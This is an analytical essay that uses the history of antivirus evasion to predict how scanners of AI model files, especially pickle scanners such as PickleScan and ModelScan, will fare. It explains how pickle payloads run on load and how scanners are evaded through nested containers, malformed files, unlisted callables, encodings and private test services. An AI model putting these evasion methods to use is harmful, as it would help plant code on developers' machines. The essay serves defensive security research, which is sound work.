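# What the History of Antivirus Evasion Predicts for Scanners of AI Model Files

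## What virus scanners and model file scanners do

Antivirus software inspects the files on a computer and reports the ones it recognises as malicious. The first products appeared in 1987, a year after Brain, one of the first PC viruses to spread widely, and their makers have competed with the people who write malicious software (malware) ever since. AI models now raise a similar problem. Developers share trained models as files, mostly through public websites called hubs, and some of those files can run code on the computer that opens them. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts almost 2.2 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Hugging Face and many of the companies that use such models therefore run model scanners, which inspect a model file for malicious content before anyone uses it. These scanners draw heavily on antivirus software.

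### Signatures, misses and false positives

The classic antivirus method is to search files for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, publishes its signature format. *Body-based Signature Content Format* defines the basic kind as a fragment of the malware's body written in hexadecimal, with two characters per byte and optional wildcards. To create a signature, an analyst obtains a sample, picks out a stretch of bytes that legitimate software is unlikely to contain, and adds it to the database.

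ClamAV's *Extended signature format* puts three more fields around the fragment: the name to report, the type of file to search, and the position in the file. Here is an invented signature for a harmless phrase:

`Example.Greeting:0:*:48656c6c6f{1-3}776f726c64`

The 0 stands for any type of file and the asterisk for any position. The hexadecimal spells "Hello", then allows a gap of one to three bytes of any value, then spells "world". This signature matches "Hello world" and "Hello, world" but not "hello world", because a lowercase h is a different byte from a capital one. A signature can also specify a much narrower position, such as a set distance from the end of the file or from the entry point, where a program starts to run, with some room to shift. Wildcards and shifting positions let one signature cover several slightly different copies of the same malware.

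A signature scanner compares a file against a database of signatures and returns the name of a signature that matched, or nothing. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs ClamAV on every file each time someone uploads a change, and gives the file a badge that reads "ok" or "infected". If a file has no badge, its scan may still be pending or may have failed, so a missing badge does not mean the file is clean.

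A miss is a malicious file that the scanner passes. "Nothing found" means only that no pattern in the database occurs in the file, so malware that shares no pattern with earlier samples gets through until someone catches a copy and writes a signature for it. The 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls antivirus software highly effective against known malware and much less effective against malware tailored to one victim or a small group.

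A false positive is the opposite error, a harmless file reported as malicious. It can do as much damage as a virus. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus product wrongly flagged a core component of Windows XP as malicious, and affected machines restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. Signature writers have to trade one error against the other, because a shorter or looser pattern catches more variants of the malware but also flags more harmless files.

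### What a model file holds

Most of a model file is weights, the numbers that training produces, often billions of them. The file also contains metadata, such as the name and shape of each block of numbers, settings, and sometimes the vocabulary used to turn text into numbers. Some formats can also carry code, or instructions that cause code to run. Software called a loader reads all this into memory for use.

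The format that matters most for security is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, uses it internally. Ohayon and colleagues describe a current PyTorch file as a ZIP archive containing a pickle file alongside other files and metadata, so a scanner has to open the archive before it can look at the pickle.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. It stores weight values and a description of their layout, with no instructions to execute. GGUF, released in August 2023, packs weights and metadata into one file for fast loading, especially of large language models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) notes that safetensors has passed independent security audits, but that pickle is still very widely used.

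Many language models come with a chat template, stored either in a separate file or in the metadata of a GGUF file. The template specifies how the loading software should turn a conversation into the single string that the model takes as input. It is written in a templating language and can contain conditions and loops, so it is a small program.

### How a pickle file runs

The manual for Python's *pickle* module opens with the warning "Only unpickle data you trust," because a pickle file is a program. Comments in Python's source code describe it as a sequence of opcodes, or elementary instructions, for a small virtual machine. The machine keeps its working objects on a stack, a pile where instructions add to the top or take from it. It also has a numbered store for objects that it will need again. It executes each opcode once, in order, with no loops or conditions, until it reaches the opcode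 STOP. The load then returns the object on top of the stack.

Most opcodes only put data on the stack or assemble it into lists and similar structures. The danger comes mainly from opcodes that import a callable (a Python function or class) by name and opcodes that invoke a callable already on the stack. A harmless five-line program that builds the complex number 3+0j uses both kinds.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
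|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins complex` | Imports the callable `complex` from Python's `builtins` module | `complex` |
| INT `3` | Pushes the number 3 | `complex`, `3` |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the top item in a one-item tuple, the form in which a callable receives its arguments | `complex`, `(3,)` |
| REDUCE | Takes both items off, calls `complex` with the argument 3 and pushes the result | `3+0j` |
| STOP | Takes off the top item and returns it as the loaded object | empty |

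These lines don't contain the code of `complex`, because Python saves functions and classes by name only. The machine that loads the file must already have the module that defines them. The designers chose this so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix. An attacker who writes a pickle by hand is therefore limited to callables that exist on the victim's machine.

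That is a weak limit, because the standard loader imports any name it finds in the file, and Python comes with callables that start other programs or run a string of source code. If an attacker replaces `complex` with one of these and the 3 with a suitable argument, the same five instructions run the payload, the part of a malicious file that does the harm. This happens when the file is loaded, even if nobody uses the model. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that the import alone can be enough, because Python may execute code in a module when it imports it.

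A scanner that rejected every pickle that imports or calls anything would reject many harmless models. A class can specify a callable and arguments for rebuilding its objects, and Python writes that specification into the file. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose saved objects call one of the library's own functions to load the weights. They also describe a real case, a model from the flair library that identifies names in English text and has been downloaded over a million times. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of its imports as suspicious. The researchers concluded that the model was harmless, but only after comparing its operations by hand with the library's source code, which few users will ever do.

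As a partial safeguard, older versions of Python checked whether certain callables were marked as safe for loading. Version 2.3, released in 2003, removed the checks. According to comments in Android's copy of the source, nobody had done enough security analysis to support the claim that marked callables were safe, and no use of pickle justified the effort.

### The attacker

The attacker can publish a model and wants to run code on the machine that loads it. They control every byte of the file and choose its format, but they do not control the victim's computer or the library that loads the model. Kellas and colleagues make the same assumption. They write that the payload can run while the model loads, or later, when the victim uses the model, if the file has replaced part of the loaded object with a reference to the payload. Malicious pickles that researchers have found on Hugging Face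 gathered details about the machine, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, which gives the attacker a command line on the victim's computer.

Someone who loads a malicious model file may not notice the attack. McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, took a working sentiment classifier and added a command that read his own Google Cloud credentials file. The altered model ran the command when it was loaded and still gave the expected prediction.

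Downloading models only from trusted sources is not enough either. Ohayon and colleagues list ways for a malicious file to arrive under a trusted name, including leaked access keys and the hijacking of well-known repositories. A harmless repository can also depend on a harmful one. A separate problem is that an attacker can alter a model's weights so that it misbehaves on chosen inputs. This attack doesn't need any code to run when the model loads, so a scanner that looks for code won't detect it.

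### The defences now in use

General antivirus engines are the part of model file scanning taken most directly from traditional virus scanning. They find ordinary malware uploaded alongside a model, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. A likely reason is that a malicious pickle can be very short and consist almost entirely of names and opcodes that also occur in harmless files, which leaves little for a ClamAV-style signature to match.

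Specialised scanners fill that gap with blocklists, which list what is forbidden and let everything else pass. PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face runs on uploads, reads the opcodes without executing them, collects the names of all callables the file would import, and compares them with its lists. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, checks pickle files in a similar way and also covers several other formats. When McRee ran ModelScan on the sentiment model, it found no issues in the original but flagged the altered copy as critical because of the callable the added command used. Hugging Face shows such results to users and leaves the decision to them.

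A signature describes malware that somebody has already seen, whereas an entry on a blocklist of callables describes an ability, such as starting another program. The entry therefore applies to every file that refers to that callable by name, including new files, but it also catches harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of the files that scanners flag as unsafe on Hugging Face are false alarms. JFrog built its scanner, which also runs on the hub, partly to reduce that percentage, and Hugging Face notes on its *Third-party scanner* page about the tool that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

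Scanners also still miss malicious files. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that nobody can write a complete blocklist, because it would have to cover the dangerous callables in virtually every Python library. The security firm easily uploaded a malicious file to the hub without the scanners there detecting it. CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports a similar criticism of PickleScan from a researcher at ReversingLabs, another security firm, who said that such lists adapt poorly when threats change.

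Restricted loaders instead work from an allowlist, a list of what is permitted, and refuse everything else. An example in Python's manual permits five harmless classes. One of them is `complex`, so the five-line program above would load, but a request for any callable outside the list would stop with an error. PyTorch has used its own restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, by default since version 2.6. Fickling, the tool from Trail of Bits, can enforce an allowlist on any Python program that loads pickles. PC administrators call the same idea application allowlisting, and NIST describes two modes for it. In enforcement mode, the computer refuses to run any program that is not on the list. In audit mode, it runs the program and logs the event.

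Other tools trace a file as it loads. Each time the loader looks up a class or function, Python raises an audit event, a notice that gives monitoring software the names of the module and the callable. The resulting log records the lookups that occurred, while a scanner has to infer them from the file's bytes. But the file has to run to produce the log, so a careful user would do this on an isolated machine, as antivirus firms have long done with suspicious programs.

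All four kinds of defence have earlier counterparts on the PC, so the history of antivirus software may help predict what will happen next with model files. How well it does so depends on which of the antivirus firms' problems came from the nature of detection and which came from the nature of PC software. Some would face anyone who tries to sort harmful files from harmless ones. Attackers could get hold of the scanner and test their work against it before release, and the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed in 1987 that no algorithm can detect every possible virus without error. Other problems came from the PCs of the time. A PC program is machine code that can loop, branch and rewrite itself in memory, and PC owners expected to run whatever they had bought or downloaded. A pickle program, by contrast, cannot loop, and weights can be distributed in a file that contains no program.

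## Matching known patterns, and keeping the patterns up to date

### Where scanners searched

The first viruses that infected program files were easy to catch with signatures, because each virus attached an identical copy of itself to every program it infected. According to Nachenberg's *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997), researchers at antivirus firms picked a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to the virus and present in every infection. The antivirus product then searched every program on the computer from beginning to end for all such signatures.

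This soon became too slow. A scanner had to look for hundreds of signatures in programs that were hundreds of kilobytes long, on 4.77 MHz processors. Antivirus firms noticed that almost all viruses were shorter than 4 KB, and that most sat at the beginning or end of the infected program. A scanner could therefore find the great majority of viruses by searching less than 8 KB of each file, or 2% of a 400 KB program.

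Entry-point scanning narrowed the search further. Almost all of these viruses took over the entry point, because code there is certain to run when the user opens the program. A virus either put itself at the entry point or changed the instructions there so that they jumped to its own code. The scanner followed the same route:

1. Find the program's entry point and call that position E.
2. Read the instruction at E.
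3. If the instruction jumps somewhere else, set E to the destination and go back to step 2.
4. Search the bytes at E for signatures.

Nachenberg compares the infected program to a notepad with instructions for sending a fax. The virus changes the first line to "Skip to step 6" and writes its own instructions from line 6 onwards. A scanner that follows the skip only has to search from line 6.

Each shortcut also left viruses a place to hide, because it relied on virus writers' habits rather than on anything a virus has to do. A scanner that searches only the two ends of a file will miss a virus in the middle, and one that starts at the entry point will miss a virus that lets the host program run normally for a while before taking over. Virus writers later used both hiding places. They could easily find out where a product stopped searching by buying a copy and testing it.

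A pickle program has no such hiding places of its own, because it runs straight through and a scanner can read every opcode. But the scanner first has to find the pickle inside the model file. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, traced how five common AI libraries load models and found 22 routes to a pickle, some through a compressed file and others through one archive inside another. They put an obvious payload at the end of each route and ran four scanners on the results. All four missed 19 of the 22 because they opened only the most common kinds of container. Like the early virus scanners, they had the right patterns but did not search everywhere the code could be.

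Liu and colleagues also found nine kinds of error that an attacker can trigger with a malformed file to end a scan early. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners. A failed scan should not count as a pass, and PickleScan can report the difference through its exit codes. According to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, PickleScan copies these codes from ClamAV: 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. This helps only if the scanner detects the error and the calling software checks the code.

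### Why short signatures cause false positives

Once signatures worked, virus writers began to encrypt the body of the virus with a different key in each infection, so it looked different every time. Only the small routine that decrypted the body stayed the same, so researchers took their signatures from that routine. It usually had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, enough to recognise many encrypted viruses. But Nachenberg writes that these shorter signatures made scanners more likely to flag clean programs and to name the wrong virus in infected ones.

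A rough calculation shows how much the length matters. Suppose a scanner compares S signatures, each n bytes long, with N positions in a harmless file of random bytes. The expected number of accidental matches is

N × S / 256ⁿ

because each byte has 256 possible values. Take a file of 100,000 bytes and 10,000 signatures, roughly the number of DOS viruses that Nachenberg counted in late 1996. With signatures of three bytes, the scanner would find about 60 accidental matches in every file. With four bytes it would find one in every four or five files, with five bytes one in about 1,100 files, and with ten bytes practically none.

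False matches are more likely in real programs than in random bytes, because compilers repeatedly produce the same instruction sequences and a decryption loop can look much like a loop in ordinary software. A ten-byte signature from such a loop can therefore match harmless programs even though the formula gives a negligible risk.

Antivirus firms responded with a second check, which Nachenberg calls x-raying. When a short signature matched, the scanner assumed that the virus used one of several simple encryption methods and tried to decrypt the suspicious part of the file. If this revealed the body of a known virus, the scanner could identify it with confidence. X-raying often worked because many virus writers used encryption that was easy to break. But the first match still depended on a decryption routine that stayed the same from copy to copy, and virus writers later used mutation engines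 that wrote a new routine for each copy.

### The update race

New malware has a head start, because a signature takes several steps to reach users. Someone has to find a copy of the malware and send it to an antivirus firm. An analyst then chooses a pattern, the firm checks the pattern against harmless software and publishes it, and customers install the update.

*An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) gives some idea of the delay. It covers 2,940 malware samples captured in company networks. The researchers looked up each sample on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, at the time of capture and again months later. By the second check, the share of undetected samples had dropped to 4.4%. The researchers concluded that antivirus software is unsuited to stopping an attack as it begins. But two checks can't show whether the engines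 caught up within hours or only after months, and an engine on VirusTotal may lack protections that the same firm's desktop product has.

The figures also depend on what counts as a detection. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) measured this on files that users submit to the site. It found that 47% of the samples were malicious if a report from one engine was enough, and 41% if at least four engines had to agree. The files that no engine reported include both harmless programs and malware that every engine missed, and a researcher can't tell the two apart from the scan results. Such statistics also leave out malware that nobody submitted, so they probably make signature scanning look better than it is.

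### Files that appear on only one machine

A signature is only worth writing if the pattern will turn up again. Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, examined how often that happens, using 12 months of data on billions of program files from 100 million computers, whose owners had agreed to share it with the antivirus brand Norton. They defined a singleton as a file that appears on exactly one machine, and treated two files as different if even one bit differed. Among known malware files, the share of singletons rose from 75% in 2012 to 86% in 2015, so a firm that received a malicious file would usually not see that exact file again.

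The narrowest possible pattern is a hash, a short code that is calculated from the whole file and changes if any byte does. Hashes are therefore nearly useless against such files. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) found that they could identify only 16% to 18.5% of a large collection of files from VirusTotal. Fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when two files are similar, identified 17.9% to 20.7%. A byte signature can do better because it has to match only a fragment of the file, but the copies must still have a fragment in common.

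Only some malware families, which are groups of related malicious programs, spread as singletons. Li and colleagues looked at 800 families and found that 31% spread only as singletons and produced over 80% of all malicious singleton files. Another 60% never appeared as singletons, so a firm could catch one of their files once and then block it everywhere.

Most files that nobody has seen before are harmless, so novelty alone is a poor reason to suspect a file. Li and colleagues counted 80 harmless unique files for every malicious one. Microsoft's .NET system, for instance, often compiles a program on the user's own machine, and the result fits only that machine. Some companies build a serial number or licence key into each copy of their software, and an interrupted download also leaves a file that matches no other.

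Li and colleagues built a classifier that caught 92% of the malicious singletons it examined and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. If those rates applied to all singletons, where harmless files outnumber malicious ones 80 to 1, then for every malicious file there would be 0.92 correct reports and 80 × 0.014 = 1.12 false ones, so 55% of the reports would be wrong. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by first filtering out files from software known to produce harmless singletons.

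Models on a hub are probably at least as varied, since even slight further training changes a model's weights and therefore its hash. But everyone who downloads a particular version of a model gets the same file, and the hub has that file from the moment of upload. Unlike antivirus firms, the hub doesn't have to wait for a victim to send in a sample, although it still needs a way to recognise the file as malicious.

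### Testing malware in private

Malware writers can get ahead of pattern updates by testing their files against antivirus products and releasing only those that go undetected. VirusTotal is a poor place to do this because it shares uploaded files with antivirus firms, so a market grew for scanning services that promised not to share them.

Ruslans Bondars operated Scan4You, one of the largest counter antivirus services, from Latvia from at least 2009 until 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, customers paid a fee to learn whether antivirus products would detect their files. They could upload files anonymously, and the service promised not to share them with the antivirus industry. It had at least thousands of users, one of whom tested malware that later stole about 40 million credit and debit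 card numbers from shops in the United States.

Scan4You also had an interface that other programs could use. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected over 11 million computers, built the service into the toolkit so Citadel's users could test their malware without visiting the website.

When attackers can test files against a scanner automatically, its average detection rate is a weaker guide to how well it protects against a careful attacker. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of the altered versions an attacker might produce. If each attempt is independent, the attacker needs ten attempts on average to find a version that passes. If the scanner catches 99%, the attacker needs a hundred, which is still little work for a program. The attacker then releases only the version that passed, and the scanner detects none of the copies on the day of release.

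A US court sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison in 2018, but similar services continued. On 27 May 2025, police in several countries seized AVCheck. INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* quotes Dutch police as saying it was one of the most widely used services of this kind in the world. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that the same operation took down three sites for crypting, the use of software to alter malware so that antivirus programs have difficulty detecting it. Criminals could alter a file at one site and check the result at another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that US investigators had bought the services undercover to confirm what they did.

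### Names instead of bytes

Byte signatures transfer poorly to model files. Protect AI's *Model Files are Invisible Viruses*, an undated post from the company behind ModelScan, describes a small test with five antivirus products. The company made three malicious versions of a harmless model, each of which opened a reverse shell. The first contained a plain Python script. The second contained the same script in base64, a common way of writing data with a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. The third used a reverse shell from Metasploit, a well-known attack toolkit. To make detection easier, the testers put the name of a famous Metasploit tool into the plain script.

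None of the antivirus products detected the base64 version. AVG and Avast, which have the same owner and are nearly identical, caught the plain script, but Microsoft Defender and Bitdefender missed it. Malwarebytes missed all three versions, and ModelScan detected all three. The test is weak evidence about antivirus software today, because Protect AI sells a model scanner and chose the files, and the products have had time to improve. But the AVG and Avast results are what one would expect from byte signatures, because a trivial change of encoding removed the bytes that had identified the file.

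A blocklist of callables is also a list of signatures, but its patterns are names. A byte signature for the whole of the harmless five-line pickle that builds the number 3+0j would stop matching if somebody changed the 3 to a 4. A blocklist entry for `complex` would match both versions, and any other pickle that imports `complex`, whatever arguments it passes.

A single blocklist entry would have caught three malicious pickles that appeared in public repositories in 2022, even though each hid its payload differently. According to HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022), the first encoded its machine code twice in base64 and the second encoded it once. The third encrypted part of its script and stored the machine code as a very large number, which it converted back by arithmetic. A signature taken from the encoded bytes of the first file would not have matched the third. The blocklist entry would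 have worked because all three called the same built-in Python function, which runs a string of text as source code.

An attacker cannot simply encode that name as well. A PC virus can decrypt itself because machine code can do arithmetic and repeat steps, but a pickle program has no loops or arithmetic opcodes. To decode anything, it has to call a Python function whose name must be readable in the file because the loader needs it. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about hidden calls, arguing that recovering a function from a disguised name normally takes callables that the scanners already ban.

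That argument holds only if the blocklist contains every callable that can look up another one. In March 2026 a researcher reported that PickleScan's blocklist was missing one, a function in Python's standard library that takes a name as text and returns whatever has that name. The name appears in the pickle only as an argument, and PickleScan did not check arguments against its blocklist. According to the advisory in GitLab's vulnerability database, this let an attacker bypass every entry on the list. Version 1.0.4 fixed the flaw.

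### How many callables are missing from the lists

Trail of Bits had argued that no blocklist can be complete. To measure how much the scanners' lists were missing, Liu and colleagues built a system called PickleCloak. They used it to search Python's standard library and three libraries that AI software commonly uses (NumPy, SymPy and pandas) for functions that a caller can use to do something dangerous. For example, a function meant for testing or debugging may run any code it receives, even though its name sounds harmless.

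The system first searched for functions that contain a dangerous operation and found 1,785 candidates. It then checked whether the caller's input could reach that operation, which left 447. Next it gave the source code of each remaining candidate to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and asked for a working example. The system ran each example to see whether it had the intended effect, and if it failed, returned the error message to the model for another attempt. In the end, 108 examples passed this check, and the researchers confirmed 104 of them by hand. They found 29 more callables themselves, 16 of them by going through cases where the model had failed. Of the 133 in total, 68 could run arbitrary code, and most of the rest could read or write files.

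The researchers then put each callable into an ordinary pickle file, which all four scanners could read. The scanner that Protect AI runs on Hugging Face did best, but it still missed 89% of them. PickleScan and Hugging Face's version of it each missed 98%, and ModelScan missed all 133.

The researchers were looking for callables that the scanners were likely to miss, and real attackers have often used obvious ones, so these percentages don't mean that the scanners miss 89% of the malicious models in circulation. The roughly 118 callables that got past even the best scanner are more worrying, because an attacker needs only one. Hugging Face's version also shows users the imports that are on neither its blocklist nor its list of safe callables, so a careful user might have noticed some of the examples. Liu and colleagues doubt that many would, because harmless models often import unlisted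 functions too, so users get used to ignoring the warnings, and because many of the dangerous names look innocent.

So far there is little sign that attackers use these methods on popular models. In December 2025 Liu and colleagues examined the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found none of the techniques from their study. Four of the models imported functions on neither of Hugging Face's lists, and Hugging Face had marked a fifth as unsafe because of a callable on its blocklist, but all five were harmless.

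PickleCloak found dangerous callables by reading the source code of public libraries, before anyone was known to have used them in an attack. Antivirus analysts in the 1990s had nothing comparable to read, so they had to wait for the next virus before they could write a signature for it. Each version of a library has a finite number of callables, so defenders could in principle check them all, and a language model makes that much less work. DeepSeek-V3 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably find more with less help. But attackers can use the newer models too, and they don't need to find every dangerous callable. Libraries also add new functions with each release, and a victim may have installed a library that nobody has checked.

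### PickleScan's published gaps

When someone reports a way to evade PickleScan, the project publishes a security advisory. The vulnerability databases of GitLab, GCVE, CIRCL and Sonatype hold copies of these advisories or records based on them. The table lists a selection to show how the repairs work in practice.

| Published | What PickleScan missed | First repaired version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
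| 3 March 2025 | Python's package installer, which can fetch and run an attacker's package | 0.0.21 | GCVE, Sonatype |
| 22 August 2025 | Two functions in PyTorch, in separate advisories | 0.0.28 | GitLab, GitLab |
| 29 December 2025 | Other dangerous functions in modules where the list named only some | 0.0.33 | CIRCL |
| 2 February 2026 | A callable that creates empty files, and a disguised call to a listed callable | 1.0.1 | GitLab, GitLab |
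| 19 February 2026 | More callables absent from the list | 1.0.3 | Sonatype, GitLab |
| 3 March 2026 | At least seven modules of the standard library that had never been on the list | 1.0.4 | GitLab |

Many of the repairs only added a name to the list. For the package installer, the advisory recommended one new line. Other gaps came from the way PickleScan compared names. In September 2025 GitLab recorded that the scanner looked for exact module names, so listing a dangerous module did not cover the modules inside it. Another advisory in GitLab's database describes an entry that included a class name, so it missed a malicious file that imported a function with the same effect under a shorter name. The developers had listed the danger, but the pattern did not match. Byte signatures can fail in the same way when a virus differs slightly from the sample.

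The December 2025 repair replaced entries for single functions with entries for whole modules. A module entry is like a shorter byte signature. It covers dangerous functions that nobody has noticed yet, but it will also flag a model that uses a harmless function from the same module. Protect AI accepted a similar risk when it blocked the callables reported by Liu and colleagues, who write that this could in theory cause more false positives.

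Repairs can be quick once someone reports a gap. According to a copy of the advisory published by Corgea, the researcher who found the seven unlisted modules had tested version 1.0.3, dated 15 February 2026. DepScope's *picklescan* listed the repaired version by 2 March, so the repair came within about two weeks of the test. But according to the advisory, no earlier version had blocked these modules, so an attacker who found the gap first could have used it at any time from PickleScan's first release until the repair.

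A scanner's clean vulnerability record can mislead for the same reason. Snyk's *picklescan@0.0.26 vulnerabilities* listed no known vulnerabilities when version 0.0.26 was 12 days old, yet that version missed 98% of the callables in the PickleCloak test. The listing was accurate about what people had reported, just as a virus scanner can be correct that a file contains no known signature.

The total number of reports is hard to interpret. *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* counts 58 entries for PickleScan since 2025 in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. An earlier count in stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* had 7 for 2025 and 15 for the first part of 2026. The yearly figures don't show when the gaps were open, because some entries appear long after the developers fix the gap. For example, OSV (2026), another vulnerability database, published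 an entry in June 2026 for a gap that the developers had closed about ten months earlier, in version 0.0.28.

A high count also doesn't mean that PickleScan is worse than an antivirus product. When ClamAV's database lacks a virus, its developers add a signature and send it to users in a routine update, rather than publish a vulnerability report for every missing virus. Most of PickleScan's 58 entries would probably count as ordinary signature updates if it were an antivirus product. None of them is in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. That is mildly reassuring, although an attack through a model file could easily go unnoticed.

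### Open scanners

An attacker doesn't need a service like Scan4You to test a pickle against PickleScan or ModelScan. Both are open source, so anyone can download them, read the lists and run as many tests as they like on an offline computer, where nobody else will see the files. Police can't shut this down, because the attacker is using the same software as everyone else.

The usual reply is that defenders can read the lists too. An outside contributor marked another module as dangerous in an early version of PickleScan, according to the release notes in Safety's *Picklescan*, and researchers found many of the gaps in the table because they could examine the code. Outside help matters for a small project. DepScope lists a single maintainer for PickleScan, 40 released versions and about 17,500 downloads a week. One person could hardly check all of Python's standard library, let alone every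 library a model might use.

Public fixes also help attackers, who can learn from them exactly what older versions miss. PickleScan's list is part of its source code, so users have to install a new version to get the new entries, whereas antivirus products normally download new signatures automatically, often several times a day. A company that installed PickleScan once and never updated it would be using a scanner with publicly known gaps. Of the 58 CVE entries, 54 have a known public exploit.

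Keeping the list secret would not stop an attacker from testing files against it. Protect AI's online scanner was the only one of the four to catch more than a few of the callables in the PickleCloak test, but this may be because its list was longer, not because it was secret. Liu and colleagues tested the scanner by uploading files to Hugging Face under the rules of Protect AI's bug bounty programme, which paid them $12,000 for their reports. A criminal could upload test files in the same way, but Hugging Face would have a copy of every attempt and a record of the account that made it.

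## Malicious code that changes its appearance

An attacker who tests malware against a scanner until a version passes needs many versions. PC virus writers generated them automatically by making viruses that looked different in every file they infected. Over about a decade, the copies had less and less in common, so antivirus firms had to change what they searched for.

### Encrypted viruses with a fixed decryptor

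Cascade was one of the first viruses to encrypt its own code. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) dates it to 1988. Cascade's decryption routine, or decryptor, stayed the same in every copy.

Nachenberg shows the effect with his notepad of fax instructions, where the words "VIRUS instructions" stand for the virus body. The virus encrypts these words by shifting every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. That number is the key. The virus leaves the decryptor readable because the person following the notepad has to carry it out.

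| Key | Decryptor | Encrypted body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From line 7 on, shift each letter back by 1 | `WJSVT jotusvdujpot` |
| 2 | From line 7 on, shift each letter back by 2 | `XKTWU kpuvtwevkqpu` |

The two encrypted bodies differ in every letter, so a signature from one would not match the other. The decryptors differ only in the key, so a signature for "shift each letter back by", with a wildcard for the number, matches both. A scanner could also ignore the decryptor and try all 25 possible shifts until readable text appeared, which is roughly how x-raying dealt with simple encryption.

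### Decryptors that vary

Virus writers then began to vary the decryptor too. Oligomorphic viruses choose from a limited set of decryptors. The Windows 95 virus Win95/Memorial could build 96. According to *Hunting For Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001), antivirus firms could have written signatures for all 96, but this was impractical and most products decrypted the body instead. Some products still missed some copies. An analyst could easily overlook a few forms, because seeing all 96 at least once would take about 500 samples on average if they were equally common.

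Polymorphic viruses, which first appeared in 1990, have too many decryptors to list. They contain a mutation engine, a program that writes a new decryptor and a matching encryption routine for each infection. The engine assembles working routines from interchangeable parts rather than altering the virus at random, because most random changes would make the infected program crash. Nachenberg writes that the more complex engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of these routines.

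The best-known engine was the Mutation Engine, or MtE, by a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger. *Mutation Engine Report* (Yetiser, 1992) describes it as a module of just over 2 KB that other people could link into their own viruses. It came with documentation and a demonstration virus, so someone who could write only a simple virus could now make it polymorphic.

MtE exploited the many ways a PC processor can do the same calculation. For example, a program can add 5 to a number by adding 8 and subtracting 3, and it can hold the number in any of several registers, the processor's small storage slots. MtE combined such choices, scattered redundant instructions through the decryptor and varied its length. Yetiser concluded that no signature, even one with wildcards, could match all the resulting decryptors.

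But the results followed a pattern. Yetiser sorted them into four types, one of which made up 91% of the samples. In another 5.5%, the decryptor did nothing and the virus was unencrypted. Three detection algorithms and one ordinary signature recognised every sample in his tests.

### Testing scanners against the Mutation Engine

In May 1992, the Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* quoted the British antivirus researcher Alan Solomon as saying that MtE "is not a threat". Less than three weeks later, Vesselin Bontchev of the University of Hamburg published test results in VIRUS-L Digest (1992), an electronic forum about computer viruses. He had run several scanners on about 9,470 files infected with an MtE virus.

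| Scanner | Infected files missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 7.9% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 7.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 0.14% |
| SCAN 89-B | 4 | 0.04% |
| FindVirus 4.19 | 1 | 0.01% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 0% |

Solomon was right that antivirus firms could deal with MtE. A 3 June update to his own product, FindVirus, cut its misses from 744 to one, but the mid-May version did not protect its users.

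A bulletin under the name of McAfee, the maker of SCAN, had advertised the four misses as 99.95% effectiveness. Bontchev objected that SCAN had failed, as had every other scanner that missed even one file. He considered a 90% detection rate acceptable across all known viruses, but thought that a scanner that missed any copy of a particular virus did not detect that virus.

His standard was strict because viruses reproduce. Ször and Ferrie, who recall that scanners sometimes missed as many as 10% of the files infected with MtE viruses, describe what happens next. The owner of an infected PC replaces the files that the scanner reports with clean backups. The virus survives in the files that the scanner missed, and infects the clean ones again with new mutations. If the scanner misses 10% of the new infections each time, and missed files stay as they are, the share of programs with an undetectable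 infection after n rounds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This passes one half after 7 rounds and 90% after 22. Eventually the virus is in every program and the scanner reports nothing.

Stolz (1992), in *Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, quotes Bontchev as saying that tests can only prove a scanner unreliable. Even a scanner that catches all of 9,469 random samples could still be missing as many as one copy in 3,200, at the 95% confidence level. Stolz thought that proving a scanner reliable was possible, although difficult. An analyst would work out from the engine's code every decryptor it could produce, and then design a detector that provably covered them all. This was conceivable because each virus carried a complete copy of its engine.

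The scanner's settings also affected detection. In one of Yetiser's tests, F-Prot 2.04 missed 3 of 1,000 samples in thorough mode and all 1,000 in quick mode.

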